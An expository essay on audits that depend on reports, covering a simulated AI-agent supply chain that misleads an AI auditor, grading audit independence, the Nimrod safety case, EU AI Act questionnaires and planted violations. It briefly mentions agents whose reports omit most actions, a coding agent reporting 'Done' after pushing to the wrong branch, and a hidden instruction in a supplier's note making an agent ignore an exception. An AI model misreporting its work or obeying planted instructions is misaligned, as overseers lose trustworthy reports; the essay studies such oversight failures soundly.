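A completion check can examine the finished work, but an auditor investigating a fault in a supply chain often can't, because each company keeps its own records and passes on only a report. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, built such a chain out of AI agents, planted a defect at a known step and asked another AI model, acting as auditor, to name the step. In cases where no agent had named the step, the auditor identified it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents.

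*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with independent records of what the agents did and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A report can also mislead when all the work in it is real. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong branch (a separate line of versions of the code), so the change the user had asked for never arrived. Hill suspects that authors tie reports to the evidence less tightly than they tie other files. If that is correct, an auditor who reads only reports is especially easy to mislead.

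### A chain with a known fault

The six steps are raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, intake at a distributor, and intake at a shop. One agent handles each step and files a report with an alarm flag, the type of anomaly, the step where the agent suspects it began, and a free-text account. The planted defect is either a quantity that contradicts earlier figures or a missing record. Arslan put it at each of steps 1 to 5 in 96 of the 480 base cases, so an auditor who always blames the same one of these steps is right 20% of the time. Step 6 never had a defect, because no later agent could have noticed it.

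Every case also had a twin with no defect, so that Arslan could count false alarms. The agents did not see one another's reports, so they could not copy each other's suspicions. Arslan ran each case and its twin under 12 sets of instructions, five times each. Each run of the whole chain, called an *episode*, used six agents, so there were 480 × 2 × 12 × 5 × 6 = 345,600 requests for each of the two models that played the agents, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

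Before collecting the data, Arslan publicly registered the hypothesis that agents who share responsibility would raise the alarm less often than agents who are individually responsible, and that this gap would widen as more companies divided the six steps among them. Arslan used the 12 sets of instructions to test this hypothesis, and the data did not support it. The estimated effect was +1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini (95% interval −3.1 to +5.2) and −1.3 for Claude Haiku (−4.1 to +1.5).

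The findings about the auditor have a different standing, and Arslan labels each of them.

| Analysis | Status |
|---|---|
| Shared responsibility and the number of companies | Registered hypothesis, not supported |
| Auditing from reports compared with auditing from documents | Planned in advance as a description, but the auditor's input differed from the plan |
| Results split by whether an agent named the true step; false alarms; deletion of the agents' conclusion; second auditor | Exploratory |
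| Stronger auditors; second kind of supply chain | Each planned before its own data collection, but after the original registration |

Under the registered plan, the auditor would read the messages passed between the steps. The finished system had no such messages, so Arslan used the filed reports instead. This change matters because the reports contain the agents' conclusions, which turned out to cause much of the harm.

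### An auditor that repeats what it reads

The auditor was Qwen3-30B, whose developer made neither of the agents' models. The table shows how often it named the right step.

| Episodes with a defect | Auditor reads | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | reports | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| All | documents | 63.9% | 63.3% |
| An agent named the true step | reports | 70.5% | 80.6% |
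| An agent named the true step | documents | 76.7% | 69.1% |
| No agent named the true step | reports | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| No agent named the true step | documents | 60.3% | 69.4% |

A score of 4.1% is far below the 20% expected from random guessing. Always naming step 5 would have scored 31% in that group. An auditor that only lacked information would score near chance, so this one must have been misled. In 95% of all episodes, it named a step that some agent had suggested. GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were poor because it named step 1 for 95% of missing records, regardless of which document was missing or where it went missing. In 59.5% of its episodes, no agent named the true step, compared with about 27% for Claude Haiku.

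Accuracy understates how much information the reports lost. *Mutual information* measures how much the auditor's answer reduces uncertainty about which step was at fault. It is zero for an auditor that always blames the same step and about 2.3 bits for one that is always right. With GPT-4.1 mini agents, mutual information was 1.07 bits when the auditor read the documents and 0.07 bits when it read the reports.

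Other studies find that the material an AI judge reads can matter more than how capable the judge is. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that complete records of a run improved fault tracing by up to 76% over partial records. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for unsupported claims with or without the source text. The score averaged the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The worst judge with the source text scored 0.775, higher than the best judge without it, which scored 0.587.

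Arslan also ran the auditor on clean episodes, with a prompt saying there might be no defect. In 7,996 episodes where every agent had stayed silent, it accused nobody. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku agents. With Claude Haiku agents, it reported a defect in 74.7% of these false-alarm episodes but in only 40.4% of the episodes that had a defect.

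Arslan concludes that the auditor relays accusations more than it checks them. The false alarms support this better than the 7,996 silent episodes do, because a perfect auditor would also accuse nobody in a clean episode. Defective episodes in which every agent stays silent would be a harder test, but the results do not report those separately.

Arslan tested seven other models on 300 steps each from defective episodes. Three never raised an alarm, although their reports were complete and coherent. An auditor who acts only on alarms will always pass a chain of such agents, whatever goes wrong in it.

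The wording of the auditor's prompt also affected the results. An earlier version stated there was a defect, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 83.3% (Claude Haiku) of the clean episodes where the agents had been silent. Arslan discarded those results because they measured obedience to the prompt. Asserting a defect did not improve accuracy on defective episodes either. With GPT-4.1 mini agents, accuracy was 26.0% under the assertive prompt and 38.2% under the neutral one.

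### Deleting one clause

Reports and original documents differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what in the reports misled the auditor. Arslan therefore deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from each report and left the alarm, the anomaly type and the free text unchanged. In the table, a suggestion counts as wrong if no agent named the true step.

| Agents | Their suggestion | Accuracy with the clause | Without it | Change in points (95% interval) |
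|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 (35.3 to 46.9) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | correct | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 (−25.5 to −4.9) |
| Claude Haiku | wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 (22.6 to 30.6) |
| Claude Haiku | correct | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 (−12.6 to −5.6) |

Both versions of the reports contained the same observations, so the stated conclusion itself caused part of the failure. It was not the only cause, because accuracy on GPT-4.1 mini's wrong suggestions rose only to 45.2%, below the 60.3% reached with the documents.

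Several checks support the result. Without the clause, the auditor declined to answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 34.8% with it, so it did not gain accuracy by avoiding hard cases. The free text gave away the true step in only 4 of 5,864 episodes for GPT-4.1 mini, but in nearly a third for Claude Haiku. When Arslan excluded those episodes, Haiku's gain fell from 26.7 to 20.1 points. Arslan had also run the two versions two days apart, so the provider could have changed the auditor's model in between. When Arslan repeated both in one shuffled run, the gain for GPT-4.1 mini was 41.3 points, almost the same as before.

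### When removing the conclusion pays

An organisation can't delete only the wrong conclusions, since it doesn't know which ones are wrong. It has to choose one report format for all cases. Let w be the share of episodes in which no agent names the true step. Arslan's formula adds up the gain in those episodes and the loss in the rest. With the figures for GPT-4.1 mini,

change in accuracy = 41.2w − 14.7(1 − w)

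This is zero when w = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) = 14.7 / 55.9, or about 26%. Deleting the conclusion helps on balance if the agents are wrong more often than that. Both 14.7 and 41.2 are uncertain, and combining the least and most favourable ends of their intervals gives a break-even anywhere from about 9% to 42%.

GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 59.5% of episodes, far above the break-even rate. Claude Haiku's break-even rate, calculated the same way, is about 25% (9.0 / 35.7). It was wrong in about 27% of episodes, so deletion should make almost no difference, and overall accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 63.5%.

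The formula fits GPT-4.1 mini less well. It predicts an overall gain of 18.6 points, but the reported rise, from 26.0% to 35.5%, is only 9.5 points. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Combining the two groups also gives a starting accuracy of 31%, not 26%, so the overall figures probably cover a different set of episodes. Both the predicted and reported figures show a gain, but its size is better measured directly than predicted from the formula.

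To use the formula, an organisation must estimate w from cases that resemble its real work and whose answers it already knows. Arslan suggests a less drastic alternative to deletion: recording observations and conclusions in separate fields. The company can then withhold the conclusions from the auditor but still show them to staff who need a quick lead.

### Stronger auditors and a second supply chain

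When the agents' suggestions were wrong, a second auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained 38.3 points with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 25.9 with Claude Haiku agents. Arslan then tried GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with 200 episodes per agent model where the suggestion was correct and 200 where it was wrong. Arslan also built a different chain in which six vendors deliver software, from taking in the source code to releasing the product. The table gives accuracy when the agents' suggestion was wrong, first with the clause and then without it.

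| Test | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | 5.0% → 28.1% | 16.0% → 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | 13.5% → 52.5% | 46.0% → 76.5% |
| Software delivery chain | 6.8% → 54.5% | 11.5% → 72.6% |

All six gains were statistically significant. GPT-5 recovered less than the much smaller Qwen model (28.1% against 45.2%), so capability alone did not make an auditor independent. Sonnet 5 was harder to mislead about Claude Haiku's episodes, but the agents' conclusions still lowered its score on them by 30 points.

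The loss from deleting correct suggestions varied much more. With GPT-4.1 mini agents, it was 30.0 points for one of the stronger auditors and 17.5 for the other. Combining even the smaller loss with GPT-5's gain of 23.1 points would put the break-even at 43%. In the software chain there was no measurable loss, so deletion would improve results overall even if the agents were seldom wrong. Arslan attributes this to the software records, which contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the fault unaided. The 26% figure therefore applies only to one auditor, one model and one kind of record. Both chains were simulations, and nobody has yet run the experiment on companies' real reports.

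### Is this only anchoring bias?

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring*, in which people who have just seen a number shift their estimates towards it, even if it is arbitrary. (This is unrelated to the anchored expectations in Canedo's tests.) Language models do this too. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. Across 11 models, anchors clearly shifted the answers to between 22% and 61% of the questions. Models that reason at length before answering did best, but none of the remedies the researchers tried removed the effect.

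Arslan accepts that anchoring may well be the mechanism here too, but the practical advice differs. Huang and colleagues chose anchors that gave the model no useful information, so any shift towards them was an error and removing them could only help. An agent's suspicion, however, is sometimes good evidence. When Claude Haiku agents had named the true step, the auditor did better from their reports (80.6%) than from the documents (69.1%). An organisation that treated the effect purely as a bias would delete the agents' conclusions everywhere, including where they help.

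Uncertainty may not fully explain the effect either. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models resist an anchor when they are confident, even if they are wrong, and are swayed by it when they are unsure. In the software chain, the auditor found only 6.8% of the faults when the reports included GPT-4.1 mini's wrong conclusions, even though the records were good enough for it to find 54.5% unaided. Better records might be expected to protect the auditor by making it more confident, but Arslan did not measure its confidence, so this result is a hint at most.

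### Grading the independence of an audit

An auditor from a separate company can still depend on what the audited agents tell it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence on three scales instead of declaring it independent or not. The paper uses *substrate* to mean the technical parts that an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools and hosting.

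| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators | A second team in the same reporting line | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays |
| Shared substrate | Same model, tools and hosting | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, or a fixed program for the main checks |
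| Who could alter the evidence | The agent, since it is the agent's own account | The operator or provider, who holds the logs | Nobody unnoticed, once an outside witness has recorded it | Nobody unnoticed, even before that, because secure hardware attests which code produced it |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an agent that matches invoices with orders and flags exceptions. If the agent certifies its own work each month, which is a self-attested check, the audit scores 0 on all three.

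Suppose an internal audit team repeats the matching with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the grade is still 0. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note made the first agent ignore an exception, it would probably work on the second agent too. An operator who rewrites the logs can also hide an exception from both agents.

Grading an audit by its lowest score makes sense when an opponent can choose where to attack, because strength on the other two scales won't help. It is harsher on an audit meant to catch accidents, because ordinary mistakes aren't aimed at the weakest point. The grade also hides differences between audits. In the researchers' model, an internal team with a different substrate and secure records catches more in the worst case than an audit that scores 2 on every scale (51.6% against 45.8%), although the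 team's overall grade is only 1. The researchers therefore want auditors to publish all three scores.

All of this is theoretical. The abstract says that the internal audit "surfaces 5.9%" of the faults it could in principle see, but Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that figure from values they chose. They assume that when the first agent misses a fault, the second misses it for the same reason 90% of the time. The second agent catches nearly all of the remaining 10%, or 9.9% of the total, and the team reports 60% of those, which gives 5.9%. Other plausible values give results between 2.0% and 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to test the model by planting known faults in agents and auditing them at each substrate grade. Some audits of AI agents already use planted misconduct in a similar way.

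Measurements from other tasks do support the idea behind the substrate scale. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking solutions were biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. The paper presents this difference as descriptive, because models that find different numbers of errors will also overlap less.

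Changing the vendor may help less than it appears to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.391. The standard formula for the number of independent votes among n correlated judges gives

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better models may give worse second opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's figure to set their value for substrate grade 2, and say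 that it is untested whether the figure carries over from language tasks to audits.

Arslan's experiment exposes a gap in the three scales. The original auditor used a different vendor's model but read the agents' own accounts, so its overall grade would be 0, which fits its poor results. Deleting the agents' conclusion changed accuracy by 41 points but would change none of the three scores. Signing the reports and storing them in secure hardware would raise the evidence score to 3, but the line "Suspected origin: step 1" would mislead the auditor just as much. The evidence scale grades who could have altered a record, but the problem here was a wrong guess that the agents had reported sincerely.

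A secure record can also be incomplete, so the revised protocol requires each record to include a statement of what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses for changes and set aside 82 because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of these, the reading had stopped at exactly the program's size limit. A hash of such a reading is genuine, but it doesn't cover the rest of the page. The same company found 298 pages whose content had changed, and 294 of them were the same length as before, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed those 294 changes.

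## The Nimrod safety case and compliance reports made from templates

Arslan's auditor read reports from agents that had at least handled the documents at their own step. An organisation can also demand a report and receive one on something nobody has properly examined. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, before a fire destroyed one over Afghanistan in 2006.

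A *safety case* is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Until 1974, British law mostly prescribed specific safety measures for each industry, usually after an accident showed they were needed. Later laws set goals and left operators to show how they met them, since operators know their own equipment best. Safety cases became compulsory for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and for military aircraft in September 2002.

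The benefit of a safety case comes from searching for hazards, which a good argument requires. But the people who rely on a safety case mostly see a document, which someone can write without doing the search.

### Who wrote, advised on and accepted the safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the wider causes, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The duct and the valve that released the fuel were both working as designed, so quite possibly nothing on the aircraft had broken. The danger was in the design, which engineers had created in three stages, around 1969, 1979 and 1989. Maintenance inspections look for parts that no longer match the design, so they could easily miss a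 hazard of this kind, which a safety case should find.

Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence accepted that work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire at the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

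The project team put a relatively junior person in charge and signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes an email in which the company maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". Most of the wreckage did disappear, and this uncertainty somewhat weakens Haddon-Cave's claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.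 It weakens his findings about the safety case itself much less, because hazards were left open and reports unread whatever started the fire.

### Thirty years of flying as evidence

According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down what they already knew, so preparing the safety case became a matter of paperwork and ticking boxes.

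A long record of safe flying is only weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. By the same 3/n rule that gave the limits for the GDPR monitor, the true rate could still be as high as one fire in 100,000 hours. At 10,000 flying hours a year, the fleet would then lose one aircraft a decade. The Nimrod's real record had a further weakness. Engineers fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only around 1989, so earlier flights provided no evidence about it. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

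The assumption also made it easy to accept statements that nobody had compared with the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone around the duct | The zone had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
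| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

Flight crews could have corrected the second claim, and maintenance staff could have corrected the third and fourth. But operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know the safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The first claim may have been the most harmful, because a reader who believes a fire would be detected and put out has less reason to ask how one might start.

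### A signature that could not depend on the findings

The Ministry of Defence's procedure for safety cases allows for a negative verdict, with a section on what to do when a case concludes that the system is not safe enough. Whether any finding could have led to that verdict for the Nimrod differs from step to step.

BAE Systems' analysis could produce unwelcome findings, and it did. It left some hazards open, which meant that nobody had yet shown their risk to be acceptable. The check lost its ability to fail when QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed without anyone there having read the reports. QinetiQ would have signed even if the first page had said that the duct would set fuel alight. For hazards that appeared only in the reports, the signature therefore had a false-accept rate α of 100%. QinetiQ's only other chance to learn of the open hazards was the handover meeting, where BAE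 Systems withheld the number of them and QinetiQ's representative asked no useful questions.

The project team's acceptance was little better, although someone there may have read part of the reports. Its later rating of H73 was a different kind of failure, because the team did assess the hazard and could have rated it intolerable. The rating was a false accept, wrong and based on poor grounds.

A rule that nobody may sign while any hazard is open would have stopped the handover in 2004, and applying it takes no engineering judgement. But it would have let H73 through after the third phase, because the project team had by then given that hazard a rating. The rule tests whether somebody has made a decision about each hazard on the list, not whether the decision is right. It also misses hazards that never reached the list, such as the position of the fuel valve just in front of the zone with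 the duct.

In 2008, Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a similar trap, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual summarises. An author writes that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as evidence. Whether the claim is true depends on what people wrote in the log and why, so citing the log only looks like an argument.

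An audit might have caught this, but Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tend to examine the process and ignore the substance. He cited a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who complained that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate. An auditor who followed only the paper trail would have found the independent adviser's signature in place.

### Decoupling and ritual

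The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had offered a general explanation of such behaviour in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because regulators, funders and professions expect to see them. These make the organisation legitimate, whether or not they help with the work. When the expected structure and the actual work conflict, the organisation keeps them separate, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. People avoid close inspection because it would reveal the gap, and they presume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

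QinetiQ's signature fits this description well. QinetiQ presumed that BAE Systems had done its job and gave the project team the independent approval that everyone expected. The explanation holds even if nobody was dishonest, although Haddon-Cave did accuse BAE Systems of deliberate concealment.

Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling most likely where results are hard to measure, as in schools, and less likely in factories, where anyone can inspect the product. An air force is like a factory in that everyone can see whether an aircraft flies, but a hazard that has not yet caused an accident gives no visible result, however badly people have assessed it. For such hazards, an engineering organisation may have little more feedback than a school does.

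Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument about auditors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He described how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they increasingly examine the systems it uses to control itself. Their reports then provide reassurance but may contain little information about the work. An organisation can respond by keeping the audited system separate from its work or by reshaping the work until it is easy to audit. Power also observed that when an audit fails, people usually call for more auditing and seldom doubt its value.

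A simpler explanation for the Nimrod safety case is that the people responsible were overstretched. While they were preparing it, the Ministry of Defence was going through repeated reorganisations, and the body that supported its equipment had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years, according to *The Nimrod Review*. People without enough time may leave a report unread even if they think it matters. More staff would have helped if the cause was overwork, but not if the safety case was a ritual, because they would just have produced a longer document. One accident isn't enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations, and Haddon-Cave blamed the reorganisations, the culture and named individuals.

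The Military Aviation Authority found more recently that safety cases were still too often just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim of safety. This somewhat supports Meyer, Rowan and Power, because the problem outlasted the people and reorganisations that Haddon-Cave described.

### What the documents made possible

Safety documents are useful even when they are badly written. The Nimrod safety case involved three organisations over several years, and they needed a shared record of which hazards remained and who had to deal with them. An earlier Ministry of Defence procedure gives traceability as one purpose of a safety case and defines separate terms for different kinds of review and sign-off, so that everyone knows what a signature means.

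The same records made the later inquiry possible. They allowed Haddon-Cave to establish that H73 was open at one stage and "Tolerable" at another, and to hold eight people in the three organisations primarily responsible. He would have had much less evidence if the organisations had relied on conversation. But the inquiry came after 14 people had died. A record can prevent an accident only if somebody reads it beforehand and is free to act on it.

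Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but bringing them in-house, making them shorter and more relevant, and renaming them "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) still counted "prior assumptions of safety" among the old system's faults.

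The new name was meant to change the question from whether an aircraft is safe to how it could be lost. Thirty years of flying provide plenty of support for the claim that the aircraft is safe, but anyone listing the ways it could be lost has to look at the duct. In Mayo's terms, making that list is a more severe test of the safety claim, because it is more likely to turn up evidence against the claim if the claim is false.

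The government responded by creating a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The new regulator kept the name "safety case", but its manual has a chapter on the failings of the Nimrod safety case and other common traps. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also kept safety cases, and its guide for inspectors has an appendix on the same failings.

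### Questionnaires that write compliance reports

Haddon-Cave complained that many safety cases followed the same mechanical format, and that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of them. The Military Aviation Authority, following Kelly, advises organisations to worry when every safety case in a field starts to look alike. A common format makes a missing section easy to spot, and is a problem only if a different aircraft would have received the same report. That was hard to test when each report took years, but software can produce a report in minutes, so anyone can enter different facts and compare the results.

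*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies apply the European Union's law on AI. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight of the 12 are questionnaires that turn the user's answers into a report. The researchers completed each questionnaire for six imaginary AI systems, each of which the Act treats differently, and got 48 reports.

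| AI system | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in a workplace | Prohibited |
| Screening of job applicants' CVs | High-risk, with strict duties |
| Customer-service chatbot for an online shop | Duty to be open about the use of AI |
| General-purpose model that other developers can build on | Separate duties for such models |
| Email spam filter | Minimal risk |
| Model for research only | Outside the Act |

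A tool that gave all six systems the same verdict would be useless. The published averages combine each tool's six reports. One tool's reports averaged 46 words and another's 1,023, but the averages don't show how much a single tool's report changed from the spam filter to the CV screening. The researchers have released all 48 reports, so others can make that comparison. A finer test would change one fact at a time, such as whether the police or a shop uses the system, and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

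Some of the study's other findings do show where a report cannot depend on the facts. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, arrange human oversight and protect the system against attack. Six of the eight questionnaires adapt their questions to earlier answers, and none of those six covers these duties. A company with careful data controls and a company with none would get the same report from any of the six if their answers matched.

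Tao and colleagues point out that many of the tools are designed only to classify a system by risk. A classification tool doesn't need to include questions about data controls. This becomes a problem when a company treats the classification as evidence that it complies, and several of these products have "compliance checker" in their names.

Other questions are too crude. One questionnaire classed any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban applies to its use by law enforcement in public places. A company with a lawful use could continue only by falsely stating that it did none of the things listed. Another tool avoided this problem by including the missing conditions in the question.

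The researchers saw no tool that tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a verdict. The questionnaires are therefore self-attested checks. A company that describes its system wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, gets a verdict on the system it described. It can also change its answers until it likes the result. One of the questionnaires calculates a compliance score, which readers could easily mistake for the result of a test.

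The verdict of a chatbot built on OpenAI's models depends on more than the facts of the case. For the same system, it answered "prohibited" when it ran on GPT-4o and "high-risk" when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. A company with something to hide could also object, though these examples don't show a user talking the chatbot into an error, because "high-risk" was correct both times.

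Tao and colleagues also counted sentences with at least one expression of doubt or condition, such as "may" or "if". These made up 65% of sentences in the average report, and between 34% and 92% depending on the tool. The highest figure is for very short reports, about 20 sentences in all. One report for the provider of a general-purpose model included the warning that duties for high-risk systems "may apply directly or indirectly". That warning is true whether or not the duties apply, so it cannot be wrong. Some caution is unavoidable, because how the law applies often depends on details that the tool doesn't have. The researchers suggest that a report should give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it.

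They did not settle the correct legal answer for every report, so the study gives no false-accept rate for any tool.

### An agent that followed a withdrawn policy

Software can also produce a report that is detailed and specific to the case but based on the wrong rule. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe AI agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. All three worked on the system as consultants, and theirs is the only account of it. About four in five cases went through automatically on the same day.

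The company's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The new policy reached the agents' document store automatically, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy and put customers through a check they no longer needed. Internal auditors discovered the problem, which the system's own monitoring had not reported.

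It is less certain whether a check passed without flagging the problem, because the paper gives two accounts of what happened. In one passage, the approval step and a check on the policy's version were added in response to the failure. In another, the approval step caused the failure. If the version check was already running, it would have passed every affected case, because it compared the policy in use with the latest *approved* version, which was still the old policy. If the check was added later, nothing was in place to detect the problem. In both accounts, the monitoring raised no alert while the agents broke the rule.

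The formal safeguards that Guda and colleagues propose might not have helped. The researchers prove that their final check marks a case "complete" only if the agents used an approved policy that was in force at the time. But the proof assumes that the policy store is correct. The old policy had been approved, and unless someone had entered an end date for it, the store would have listed it as in force. The researchers also suggest sending affected cases to a person when a newer version of the policy is waiting for approval.

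The same company's first logs recorded each time an agent used a tool, but not the applicant's case number. An auditor who started from a refused application could not reliably find which documents and policy checks had led to the refusal, even though the entries were in the logs. The company had to change every tool to accept and pass on the case number.

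## Planted violations in airport screening and in audits of AI agents

Internal auditors found the credit company's outdated policy only after agents had applied it to real customers. An organisation can test a control without waiting for a real violation by putting through a known bad case, called a *planted violation*, and recording whether the control responds. Engineers usually try mutants on a copy of a program or document, but a planted violation goes through the live control, with its usual staff, equipment and workload.

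Airports need this method because real threats are rare. Their share in airport baggage checks is well below 1%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). So a year without a find is as uninformative about a screener as the empty lists were about the nightly payment program.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

*Threat image projection* is software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The screener decides whether the combined image shows a threat. A screener who reports an inserted threat learns at once that it was fictional. The system records every response. The *hit rate* is the share of inserted threats that a screener reports, and the false-accept rate α for inserted threats is the share that the screener misses.

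At many airports, under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate on inserted threats falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Earlier studies reported hit rates of roughly 80% to 90%. At the European airport in the 2022 study, the hit rate was 88%, so screeners missed about one inserted threat in eight.

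Screeners can tell that some of the images are fake. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from that airport's system. The sample deliberately included extra misses, and the researchers corrected the results for this. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible flaw in the way the software had placed the threat, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They thought 26% showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

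Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. In the worst case, screeners would have caught every unrealistic image, and all the misses, 12% of the total, would fall among the 66% of images that looked realistic. The miss rate for realistic images would then be 12/66, or 18%. That is noticeably worse than 12%, but the check would still be far from one that cannot fail. This calculation leaves out cues that screeners use without being aware of them, which would not show up in the ratings. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on it also do better in a certification test.

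Because the software adds the threat to the X-ray image, it tests only how the screener interprets that image. It cannot show whether the scanner produces good images of explosives, whether staff search bags carefully or whether they would find a weapon under someone's clothes. Engineers who test industrial shutdown systems call the share of dangerous faults that a test can reveal its *proof-test coverage*.

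### Real objects at the checkpoint

In a *covert test*, someone poses as a passenger and tries to carry a mock bomb or a banned weapon through security. This tests the scanner, the screener, the procedures and any follow-up search together.

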